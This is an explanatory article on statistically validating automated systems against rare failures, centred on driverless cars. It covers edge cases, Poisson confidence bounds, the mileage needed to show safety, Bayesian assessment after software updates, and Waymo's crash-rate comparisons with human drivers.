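# Validating Automated Decisions on Rare Events: Statistical Safety Assurance in Autonomous Vehicles, Medicine and Other Domains

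## Rare events, edge cases and what a validation has to show

Statistical safety validation uses test results and operating records to establish how often an automated system fails, in which circumstances, and with what consequences. This is hardest for learned systems, whose developers fit their behaviour to data instead of writing it out rule by rule. These include driverless cars, programs that read medical scans, and language models. A learned system can work almost every time and still fail in circumstances too uncommon to have come up in its tests, so engineers have to reason about events they have seen only a few times, or never. Driverless cars have prompted the most developed methods for doing this and have the largest record of operation with no human at the controls.

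A driverless car has to learn, for example, when to stop for a school bus. Texas law requires drivers who approach a stopped school bus with its signals on to stop and remain stopped. The car therefore has to recognize the bus in its sensor data, tell whether its signals are on, predict what the bus and the people around it will do next, and wait. Neural networks commonly do the perceiving and predicting. They are mathematical functions with up to billions of adjustable numbers, which are set during training by fitting the functions to recorded examples. Engineers typically don't write a rule that defines a flashing red light. This task is hard to do reliably. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, announced a software recall after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving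 cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

### Rare situations, rare failures and rare harms

People use "rare event" to mean a situation, a failure or a harm with a very low probability per mile, per patient or per use, and it matters which one they mean.

Rare events include both rare situations and rare failures in ordinary situations. A flooded road is a rare situation, and a car that handles it badly may do so every time. A rare failure occurs when a car passes thousands of pedestrians safely in clear daylight, then wrongly predicts that one will stay on the kerb. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) include misidentified objects and wrong predictions of pedestrians' movements among the low-probability causes of danger. The title refers to the difficulty that such rarity creates for training and testing.

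Harm is usually rarer than failure, because several other things have to go wrong as well. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how these conditions are treated in ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards caused by shortcomings in a vehicle's intended functions rather than by broken parts. If a car brakes for no reason, harm follows only if somebody is exposed (a driver close behind, say), if that person cannot avoid the collision, and if the injury reaches a given severity. The rate of harm is the rate of needless braking multiplied by the three conditional probabilities. Something similar happens inside the software. Liu and Feng point out that misclassifying an object in one video frame may have little consequence, but the same error over a run of frames can be dangerous, and such a run is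 far less probable than any single error in it.

### Edge cases, combinations and unfamiliar inputs

An edge case is an unusual situation at or near the limits of what developers designed or trained a system to handle. What counts as unusual is relative. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) starts from a definition by Koopman and colleagues under which a rare situation still occurs often enough to be a problem for a fully deployed fleet. Most human drivers will never encounter a situation that occurs once in 10 million miles, but a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week, the figure NPR gave for Waymo in 2025, would encounter it about ten times a year.

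Conditions that are each unremarkable can be dangerous in combination. A system may cope with moderate rain, a curve, dense traffic or a car braking ahead, yet fail when they occur together. Rahmani and colleagues follow Vater and colleagues in calling such a combination a corner case and reserving "edge case" for a single condition at an extreme value, such as very poor visibility. However, *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, cites a source that defines edge cases as corner cases that are both uncommon and novel, so two papers that count "edge cases" may be counting different things. Real failures do not always fit a single category either. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the federal road-safety regulator, concerns Waymo cars that could enter freeway construction zones at speed. It attributes the problem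 to software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. The first cause involves a combination of conditions, while the second is a recognition error.

Inputs unlike the training data are a separate category. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines a corner case as a new observation for which P(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0 under the distribution of the training data, where *x* is the sensor data and *y* is the correct label. The paper distinguishes new objects in familiar scenes from changes that affect the whole image, such as fog or altered light. Cityscapes, a training set of street images, contains no bad weather and no aeroplanes, so both a foggy street and an aeroplane on the road would be corner cases for a network trained on it. If foggy images were added to the training set, fog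 would no longer qualify, so whether an input is a corner case depends on the training set as much as on the road.

Rarity alone is also a poor guide to danger. Rahmani and colleagues mention an odd object far from the roadway, which is anomalous but harmless. Schmidt and colleagues give the opposite case, a pedestrian who jumps out from behind a parked car. The training data may include many such scenes, but they are still difficult because the view is blocked and there is little time to react.

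The school bus, the flood and the pedestrian fall into different categories under these distinctions. Stopped school buses account for a tiny part of the miles a car drives, but they are common on school mornings. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal transport-accident investigators, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, in clear, dry daylight. The Waymo car stopped for the bus, then sent a remote-assistance agent in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. Nothing about the weather, light or road layout would mark this scene as an edge case, and the agent's wrong answer contributed to the failure.

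NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that on 20 April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed, and kept driving. The flooded road is an edge case in the strict sense, because one condition, the depth of water, was far outside its usual range. A better detector of unfamiliar inputs would not obviously have helped, because the car had detected the water and the fault was in how it responded.

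When software misreads a pedestrian, only the failure is rare. A crash record showing good conditions is not enough to establish that this happened. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes the weather as clear when a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old crossing midblock in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, but this alone does not show that the software misread the child.

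### Why reading the code does not settle the matter

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes verification, which proves that a system meets its stated requirements, from validation, which ensures that it fulfils its purpose in the environment where it will operate. Both are necessary. In separate tests, a car might meet one requirement to wait for a stopped school bus and another to keep out of the way of buses, yet still do the wrong thing on the street when the two conflict.

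An engineer can often work out what a hand-written program will do with an untried input by reading its code. The code of a neural network mostly specifies how to multiply and add its numbers, and the values of those numbers, including its weights, determine its behaviour. In practice, the way to find out what a large network does with a new image is to run it on that image, and the result applies only to that image. A general guarantee needs a mathematical proof. Corso and colleagues note that researchers can prove properties of small networks from their weights, but networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large. Engineers then have to treat the system as a black box, supplying inputs and observing outputs. Driving adds a further difficulty because a failure is a sequence of events involving the car and everyone around it, and the number of possible sequences grows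 combinatorially with their length. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) lists inductive learning, in which a system infers behaviour from examples, among five major problem areas for testing.

Waymo's recall is an example. Its software had for some time included features that keep the car from impeding buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), these features began to send cars past stopped school buses only when an August 2025 release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. An inspector who studied only the features might have found nothing wrong with them.

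### Operating conditions, exposure and failure rates

If the evidence has to come from operation, someone must define which operating conditions count. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is meant to operate. A draft United Nations regulation would require manufacturers to describe the ODD's geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other road users that the vehicle will meet, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers can also narrow the ODD, as Waymo did in its interim remedy for the flooding problem, which excluded times and places with a raised risk of flooding on higher-speed roads. This makes the car less likely to meet deep water but no better at handling it, so a flood that the weather controls miss is as dangerous as before.

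Exposure is the amount of operation in which a failure could have occurred, and the failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. The choice of unit can change the picture entirely. Betschinske and colleagues give the relation between the two most common choices, which ISO 21448 also contains:

failures per mile = encounters per mile × probability of failure per encounter

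A car that meets a stopped school bus every 10,000 miles and wrongly passes one in a hundred fails once per million miles. So does a car that meets a stopped bus only once in a million miles and passes every one, though it is much worse at stopping for buses. NPR reported that Austin's school district had documented 19 illegal passings by Waymo cars. That is few compared with the 2 million miles Waymo drives each week, but the mileage covers all its cities and every kind of road. Judging how the cars behave at school buses requires knowing how many stopped buses they met. The number of failures is also uncertain, because the regulator thought it very likely that other, similar incidents had happened.

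Splitting the rate lets engineers count encounters on the road and measure the response in staged tests, where they can produce as many buses as they like. The calculation is valid only if the staged buses resemble the real ones.

### The Poisson model and the confidence bound

Two fleets with the same failure rate will not record the same number of failures in a given month, because chance plays a part. The usual description of that chance is the Poisson model. If the rate is *r* failures per mile and the exposure is *m* miles, the expected number of failures is *rm*, and the probability of seeing exactly *k* of them is

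P(*k*) = e^(−*rm*) × (*rm*)^*k* / *k*!

At one failure per million miles, a fleet would average two failures in 2 million miles. The formula gives a probability of about 14 per cent that it has none, so a clean record over that distance is weak evidence that the failure rate is any lower.

According to Betschinske and colleagues, the model assumes that two failures practically never coincide, that the expected number of failures grows in proportion to distance, and that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. Koopman and Wagner add that the test driving must be representative of use, and they call the test lengths derived from these assumptions optimistic. Each assumption can be wrong. A software release can abruptly change the failure rate, as the August 2025 release did for school buses, and a single storm can put several cars in front of flooded roads on the same afternoon.

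A 95 per cent upper confidence bound on an event rate is calculated from the observed count by a method that, over many repetitions of the test, would give a figure at or above the true rate at least 95 per cent of the time. In the Poisson model, the bound is the rate at which that count or a lower one would have a 5 per cent chance of occurring. For example, three failures in 10 million miles give an estimated rate of 0.3 per million miles and an upper bound of about 0.78.

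### How often, and how badly

Validation has to establish how often the system fails in actual use and whether some plausible situation makes it fail badly. Corso and colleagues formulate these as separate mathematical tasks. Let *x* be a sequence of disturbances, such as the movements of other road users, and *f*(*x*) the resulting course of events. Estimating the failure probability means calculating how likely *f*(*x*) is to violate a safety requirement when *x* varies as it does in the real environment. Falsifying the system means finding any *x* for which *f*(*x*) violates the requirement. An intermediate task is to find the most probable failing sequence.

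Regulators may want evidence of both how often a system fails and how it handles dangerous situations. The UN regulation requires automated vehicles to drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers must show that they have validated their systems through simulation, track tests and road trials (UN News, 2026). Road trials provide a direct estimate of the failure rate, while engineers can use tracks and simulators to stage dangerous situations that seldom occur in road trials.

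A car can have a low overall failure rate and still fail every time in one particular situation. Suppose a regulator accepts at most one serious failure per million miles, and a company drives 10 million representative miles and counts three. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.78 per million miles, so the car passes. Now suppose a school bus half hidden by a lorry on a bend comes up once in 20 million miles, and the car drives past it every time. This adds only 0.05 failures per million miles to the average. The probability that the test included no such bus is e^(−0.5), or about 61 per cent. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would meet one roughly five times a year and fail each time, while its overall failure rate may still be well within the limit.

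Conversely, an engineer who finds the hidden bus in a simulator has learned that the car can fail there, but can't estimate the failure rate without knowing how often such buses occur. The discovery also doesn't show that other situations are safe. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that search methods of this kind tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored.

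## What failure-free operation proves about a failure rate

A long drive without a failure is evidence against a high failure rate. In the Poisson model, a car that averages *r* failures per mile has a probability of e^(−*rn*) of driving *n* miles without one. An engineer can reject the rate *r*, and every higher rate, at confidence *C* if that probability is no more than 1 − *C*. Setting e^(−*rn*) ≤ 1 − *C* and taking logarithms gives

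*n* ≥ −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*

After *n* failure-free miles, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is −ln(0.05)/*n*, or 2.996/*n*. Statisticians round this to 3/*n* and call it the rule of three. Three million failure-free miles, for example, are enough to reject a rate of one failure per million miles.

Testing a death rate takes far more driving because deaths are so much rarer. Kalra and Paddock calculated how much in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a widely cited RAND Corporation report. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse takes 2.996 / (1.09 × 10^(−8)), or about 275 million miles without a death. The requirement falls to 64 million miles at 50 per cent confidence, a level that Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes uses for components, and rises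 to 422 million at 99 per cent.

When the test is 275 million miles without a death, 95 per cent confidence means that a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass one time in twenty. It does not mean that a car that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being safer than human drivers. Safer cars often fail the test. A car with half the human death rate would complete the distance without a death only 22 per cent of the time, and a car with a tenth of the human rate would do so 74 per cent of the time.

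If one person dies during the test, the engineer needs the probability of at most one failure, which is e^(−*rn*) × (1 + *rn*). This falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is 4.744. At the human death rate, the test then requires about 435 million miles, 160 million more than with no deaths. Two deaths raise the requirement to about 578 million.

These distances are valid only if the engineer chose them in advance. A company that plans to drive 275 million miles, records a death and then extends the test to 435 million has given itself two chances to pass. With that policy, a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

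### How many miles would be enough

Because real cars crash, the failure-free distance is only a minimum. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to estimate its failure rate to within 20 per cent, and how far to show that its rate is 20 per cent below that of human drivers. They calculated all three distances at 95 per cent confidence, for deaths, reported injuries and reported crashes.

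| What the company wants to show | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no failures, that the fleet's rate is no higher than the human rate | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The fleet's rate, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| That the fleet's rate is 20 per cent below the human rate | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

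The figure of 8.8 billion miles comes from how random error shrinks as failures accumulate. With *x* failures, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.96/√*x* of the estimate, so a margin of 20 per cent requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96 failures. A fleet with the human death rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with 96 deaths, before the company could estimate its death rate this precisely.

To show a 20 per cent improvement, the company has to distinguish 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles from 1.09. If *H* is the human rate and λ the fleet's rate, the distance is

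*n* = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*H* − λ))²

The 1.645 limits the chance of passing a fleet that is no better than human drivers to 5 per cent. The 0.842 gives a fleet that is 20 per cent safer an 80 per cent chance of passing. Without the 0.842, the distance falls to 5 billion miles, but the safer fleet would pass only half the time. Because the difference between the two rates is squared, small improvements take far more miles to prove than large ones. A fleet 5 per cent safer than human drivers would need 215 billion miles.

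The formula becomes unreliable for much safer cars. It uses a normal approximation that Kalra and Paddock recommend when the expected number of failures is above 30. For a fleet 80 per cent safer than human drivers, it gives about 177 million miles, which can't be right, since even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". They imagined 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 mph, which would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion and about 500 to cover 11 billion. At the 2 million miles a week that Waymo was driving in 2025, the same distances would take under three years, 85 years and more than a century. A company can now cover the 275 million miles, the minimum required if no deaths occur, but it has to operate among the public before it knows whether its fatality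 rate is low enough.

### Objections to counting deaths

Taken together, crashes of all kinds are common enough that a large fleet can test its crash rate within weeks. An article on the website Driverless Future uses this to dispute the reasoning behind the larger figures, mainly because minor and fatal crash rates are correlated. A car that is much better than people at avoiding minor crashes is probably also better at avoiding fatal ones, so a few million miles should provide good evidence.

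The correlation is a sensible reason to expect fewer deaths, but engineers can't calculate a bound on the death rate without knowing how strong the correlation is. According to the article, minor and fatal crashes will be related differently for driverless cars than for human drivers, but it is hard to imagine a car that has few minor crashes and many deaths. Yet the car in the earlier example, which fails at every half-hidden school bus, could still have an excellent record of avoiding minor crashes.

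Driverless Future also points out that Kalra and Paddock should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths. This is correct, since two deaths in the same crash are not independent events, but it makes the task slightly harder. American roads had 32,166 fatal crashes and 35,091 deaths in 2015. Counting crashes gives a rate of 1.03 per 100 million miles, and a car would have to drive about 291 million miles without a fatal crash to match it.

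Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, objected more broadly on a mailing list for safety engineers in December 2025 that the assumptions are too simple. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that assuming the car and roads don't change is normally wrong but still useful. Under this assumption, every mile counts as relevant evidence, which is the most favourable case for a company relying on mileage alone. If the miles are too few even then, they will also be too few when some were driven with old software or on different streets.

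### Why testing runs out at very low failure rates

Engineers faced this difficulty long before driverless cars. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cited the requirement that catastrophic failure conditions in civil airliners occur less than once in a billion flying hours. They did not think this excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Human driving is far more dangerous, with roughly 270 deaths per billion hours in America, assuming an average speed of 25 mph.

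In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) calculated how long engineers would have to test life-critical software before seeing it fail. If the software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, it fails on average once in 10 billion hours. The expected wait is more than a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate. Their 1993 journal version, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reaches the same conclusion.

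Finding and fixing faults during a test improves reliability more slowly as the test goes on. Littlewood and Strigini report that in tests of a command and control system, total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They explain that the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so engineers remove them early. The remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing each one brings a smaller improvement. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

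Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could avoid the problem by building several versions of a program and taking a majority vote. Suppose three teams each write a version that gives a wrong output once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, two will be wrong together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is then about one in 100 million. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100.

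Engineers can't establish by testing that two versions fail independently, because they would have to measure how often both fail together, which is as rare as the system failure they wanted to measure. There is also good reason to doubt independence, because some inputs are harder than others, as Littlewood and Strigini point out. If one version fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, and another version is more likely to fail on it too. They cite experiments in which using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the failures had been independent.

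### What is left of the record after an update

The mileage figures above all assume that the car and the way it is used don't change, and that failures are independent. But software updates change the car every few weeks or months, so adding up miles across versions gives an average failure rate for versions that are mostly no longer in use.

The strict response is to count only the miles since the last update. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks, so each version drives 12 million miles. If nobody dies, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 25 deaths per 100 million miles, about 23 times the human rate. Because the count restarts with each update, the bound never falls below 25, however long the fleet operates.

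This seems too harsh, since most updates change little and engineers intend them as improvements. Driverless Future argues that when one car crashes, the developer can correct the fault in every car at once, so failures tend to lead to a lower failure rate, and that the company can ground the whole fleet if the fault is serious. But an expectation that updates usually help is not evidence about a particular update. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that running the new software for a long time seems to be the only way to become confident in the fix. Waymo's school-bus fault came with an update to a system that had already been driving for years.

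Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) observe in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that a company would have to redesign the car after a fatal crash, which could make the data on such crashes obsolete. The requirement of 435 million miles if one death occurs therefore assumes that the company doesn't change the car afterwards.

How much of the old version's record still counts as evidence for the new version depends on how sure the engineers are that the new one is no worse. Bayesian methods can account for this belief, unlike the classical bound.

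### Starting from a belief

In Bayesian inference, an assessor expresses their belief about the failure rate before the test as a probability distribution, called the prior, and then updates it with the test results. A common prior for a failure rate *r* is the gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to *r*^(*a*−1) × e^(−*br*). The assessor chooses *a* and *b* to match their belief, and the prior's average failure rate is *a*/*b*.

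The gamma distribution is convenient because updating it is so easy. Under the Poisson model, the probability of *k* failures in *n* miles is proportional to *r*^*k* × e^(−*rn*). Multiplying this by the prior gives another gamma distribution, with *a* + *k* in place of *a* and *b* + *n* in place of *b*. The prior therefore acts like an earlier test in which the car had driven *b* miles and failed roughly *a* times. After *n* miles with no failures, the probability of driving another *t* miles without one is

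((*b* + *n*) / (*b* + *n* + *t*))^*a*

Littlewood and Strigini used this formula with hours instead of miles. For an observer who starts from a form of complete ignorance, it reduces to *n*/(*n* + *t*), so after any failure-free period there is an even chance that an equally long one will follow. An observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first see a billion hours without failure.

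A prior belief that the car is safe can replace much of the test driving. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 200 million miles, the prior's expected death rate is a little under half the human one. An assessor then needs only 75 million death-free miles to be 95 per cent confident that the car is no deadlier than human drivers, because the prior counts as the other 200 million. With *b* = 275 million, the assessor would need no test driving.

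Nobody has beliefs detailed enough to specify an entire probability distribution for the failure rate. An engineer may be able to defend the statement "I am 90 per cent sure that the rate is below this figure", but the gamma distribution also implies exact probabilities for every other range of rates. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that these extra, unjustified assumptions do little harm when there is plenty of data but can determine the result when there are few failures or none.

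### Assuming the worst about everything else

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids those extra assumptions. The assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence can support. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the car after the test. The assessor can then claim that much confidence whatever the rest of the prior looks like.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's example. In their analysis, a developer aims to build a car 100 times safer than human drivers, with a death rate of ε = 1.09 × 10^(−10) per mile. Before any road testing, the assessor has confidence θ that the developer has succeeded. The assessor also accepts that no car can have a death rate below 10^(−15), because a tyre or an engine may fail whatever the software does. The claim to be tested is only that the car's death rate is no higher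 than the human rate, *p* = 1.09 × 10^(−8).

If nobody dies in the test, the worst prior has only two possible rates. It assigns probability θ to the rate ε, the highest that still meets the developer's goal. It assigns the remaining 1 − θ to a rate just above *p*, because a car only slightly too dangerous is the hardest kind of bad car to expose. After *n* death-free miles, the confidence that the rate is acceptable is

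θe^(−ε*n*) / (θe^(−ε*n*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*pn*))

Setting this to 95 per cent gives

*n* = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (*p* − ε)

An assessor who is 90 per cent sure that the goal has been met needs 69 million death-free miles, while one who is 10 per cent sure needs 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million is close to what the formula gives for an assessor who is 50 per cent sure. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim that the car's fatality rate is below ε, because the assessor has not stated any belief about rates below ε.

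A death increases the required mileage far more than it does in the classical calculation. For the 90 per cent assessor, Zhao and colleagues' general formula requires about 1.6 billion miles after one death, up from 69 million, whereas the classical figure rises only from 275 million to 435 million. The assessor's 90 per cent belief is compatible with a death rate as low as 10^(−15). A death is almost impossible at that rate, so if one occurs, it is strong evidence for the dangerous alternative. If the assessor raises the lower limit on the death rate to 10^(−12), the requirement falls to about 920 million miles.

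### How much an old version's miles are worth

Zhao and colleagues extended the method to software updates. Suppose that the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is just enough to satisfy the 90 per cent assessor, and the company then releases a new one. The miles still required depend on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further death-free miles needed |
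|---|---|
| 100 per cent | none |
| 99 per cent | about 19 million |
| 80 per cent | about 170 million |

An assessor who is 80 per cent confident would therefore need more miles for the new version than the old one needed from the start. This is because the two assessments begin from different beliefs. The assessor was 90 per cent sure that the old version was 100 times safer than human drivers, but is confident in the new version only relative to the old one. The worst prior assigns the full 20 per cent doubt to the possibility that the old version was almost perfect and the new one is slightly too dangerous.

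More driving by the old version can't remove that doubt, because the old car would have had a clean record in any case. In this example, the new version's required mileage never falls below about 160 million miles, however far the old one has driven. If the old version's record is extremely long, the requirement begins to rise again, because such a record makes it more likely that the old version was nearly perfect, and the assessor is worried about a nearly perfect old version followed by a worse new one.

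The same calculation applies when a company moves an unchanged car to a new city, but here it depends on how sure the assessor is that the new roads are no more dangerous for the car than the old ones. In both cases, the company must show with high confidence that very little has changed if it wants to keep relying on its accumulated evidence.

### What the logs leave out

Even when the software has not changed, an assessor may not know enough about its past failures. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that checks each manoeuvre a driverless car plans and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. An operating log may record that the monitor failed without recording which kind of failure it was.

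The missing detail makes no difference to the worst-case confidence while there are no failures, but it can make a large difference after a single failure. Salako and Muhammad calculate how many further correct decisions would restore the assessor's confidence to 95 per cent. In one of their cases, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions before it fails. An assessor who takes the type of failure into account then needs about 10 trillion more, roughly 1,000 times as many as one who ignores it.

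In another version of the problem, no number of correct decisions can make up for one missed danger. Here the assessor has assumed a minimum for the overall failure rate but not for each type of failure, so a reliable monitor might sometimes intervene needlessly but never miss a danger. Under the worst prior, a single miss then proves that the monitor is not reliable. The problem disappears if the assessor can justify assuming that every monitor makes both mistakes at least occasionally.

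These are worst cases with illustrative reliability targets, so they don't predict how much testing a real monitor would need. But they show that an assessor who lacks information about the failures can't make up for it just by choosing a pessimistic prior. A developer could avoid the problem by recording what kind of mistake each failure was, but this is hard because, when the monitor intervenes, somebody has to work out whether the manoeuvre would have been dangerous if the car had gone ahead.

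Salako and Muhammad also consider failures that are not independent, using a model in which the chance of a failure can depend on the outcome of the previous decision. If an assessor has any doubt about independence, worst-case confidence rises at first as the failure-free record grows, but eventually falls towards zero. A long run without failures may only mean that conditions have stayed easy, as when a car is driven through a dry year and its handling of floods is barely tested.

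### Where the prior belief comes from

The most serious objection to all these Bayesian results is that they depend mostly on the assessor's initial belief. Strigini accepts this, writing that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily on what confidence you can have before it". In the comparison with Kalra and Paddock, lowering the initial belief from 90 to 80 per cent raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 144 million, yet few engineers could explain why they were 90 per cent sure and not 80. An initial belief of 95 per cent reduces the distance to zero, because the assessor has then assumed the conclusion.

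Zhao and colleagues suggest grounding the belief in a separate safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. It could work without machine learning and be simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional means. It would help most with faults it can detect itself. If it depends on a neural network to recognise the danger, its own reliability is little evidence that the car will be safe when the network fails to do so. The paper leaves open how to justify beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from driverless cars.

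A developer might instead point to its past successes. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses. With no prior knowledge of the method's reliability, the probability that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To reach 90 per cent, the developer would need eight earlier systems that all met the same goal, and even this assumes that the new system closely resembles them. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers. Using only driving data, demonstrating this at 95 per cent confidence for one earlier system would take about 27 billion miles without a death. A fleet driving 2 million miles a week would need more than 260 years to cover that distance.

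## Comparing a driverless fleet with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle) in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury. Both figures depend on the benchmark rate, the human crash rate with which Waymo compares its own, and most of the difficulty is in calculating that rate fairly.

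### Counting the same kind of crash

Since 2021, a federal order has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Until June 2025 they had to report even trivial damage, while police records of crashes by human drivers leave out most scrapes. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined 736 crashes of automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported at most 22 per cent of them to the police. Comparing raw counts from the two sources would therefore make driverless cars look much worse than they are.

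Waymo concentrates on crashes with an injury or an inflated airbag, which are harder to overlook. Towing, another common sign of a severe crash, would be misleading because companies tow an automated vehicle that can't resume driving itself, however light the damage. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did.

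To count serious-injury crashes, Waymo requests the police report on each crash that its federal filing describes as serious or fatal. It counts the crash if the police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. The police reports can rule out crashes in this group but can't add others, so a crash that Waymo filed as moderate is not counted even if the police judged the injury incapacitating. Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" when the police report has not arrived in time, so the count may rise later.

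The human benchmark has to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A driverless car that collides with somebody after 100 miles has the same record as each of those drivers, but would look twice as dangerous if compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, and those crashes involved 3.3 vehicles per million miles.

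NHTSA estimates that about 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. The correction has no confidence interval and may not suit every city. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo does not correct the rates for serious-injury crashes or crashes in which an airbag deploys. If some of those crashes also go unreported, the human benchmark is too low and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

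### Weighting by where the fleet drives

Scanlon and colleagues (2024) built the city benchmarks from state crash records and mileage data, keeping only passenger vehicles and the types of road that Waymo used, which left out freeways. But crash rates also vary within a city, and a taxi service goes where its customers are. In October 2024, Waymo (2025) records, it added an adjustment that Chen and colleagues had developed. This divides the city into small cells and calculates

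benchmark rate = Σ (share of the fleet's miles in cell *i*) × (human crash rate in cell *i*)

Suppose human drivers crash 8 times per million miles in the centre of a city and twice in its suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving in the centre. They average 3.2 crashes per million miles. A fleet that does 70 per cent of its driving in the centre should instead be compared with 6.2, the average human drivers would have if they split their driving the same way. If the fleet crashes twice per million miles, its crash rate is 38 per cent lower than the actual human average and 68 per cent lower than the adjusted one.

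The RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) recommends matching locations in this way. Researchers from Waymo, IIHS and elsewhere published it in 2025 as a guide to such studies.

### Three serious crashes instead of 58

Waymo reports a 94.82 per cent reduction in serious crashes, or 55 fewer crashes, compared with the number expected of human drivers. If *E* is that expected number and *O* is the number Waymo had, then *E* − *O* = 55 and *O*/*E* = 0.0518. So *E* = 55/0.9482, or about 58, and *O* = 3.

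The city figures imply the same count, with one serious crash in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none in the other three areas. Waymo also publishes downloadable files that list each crash by its federal report number and outcome, so researchers can check the classification. The company has had to correct these files. One release listed eight injury crashes as crashes without injury, although the published rates were right.

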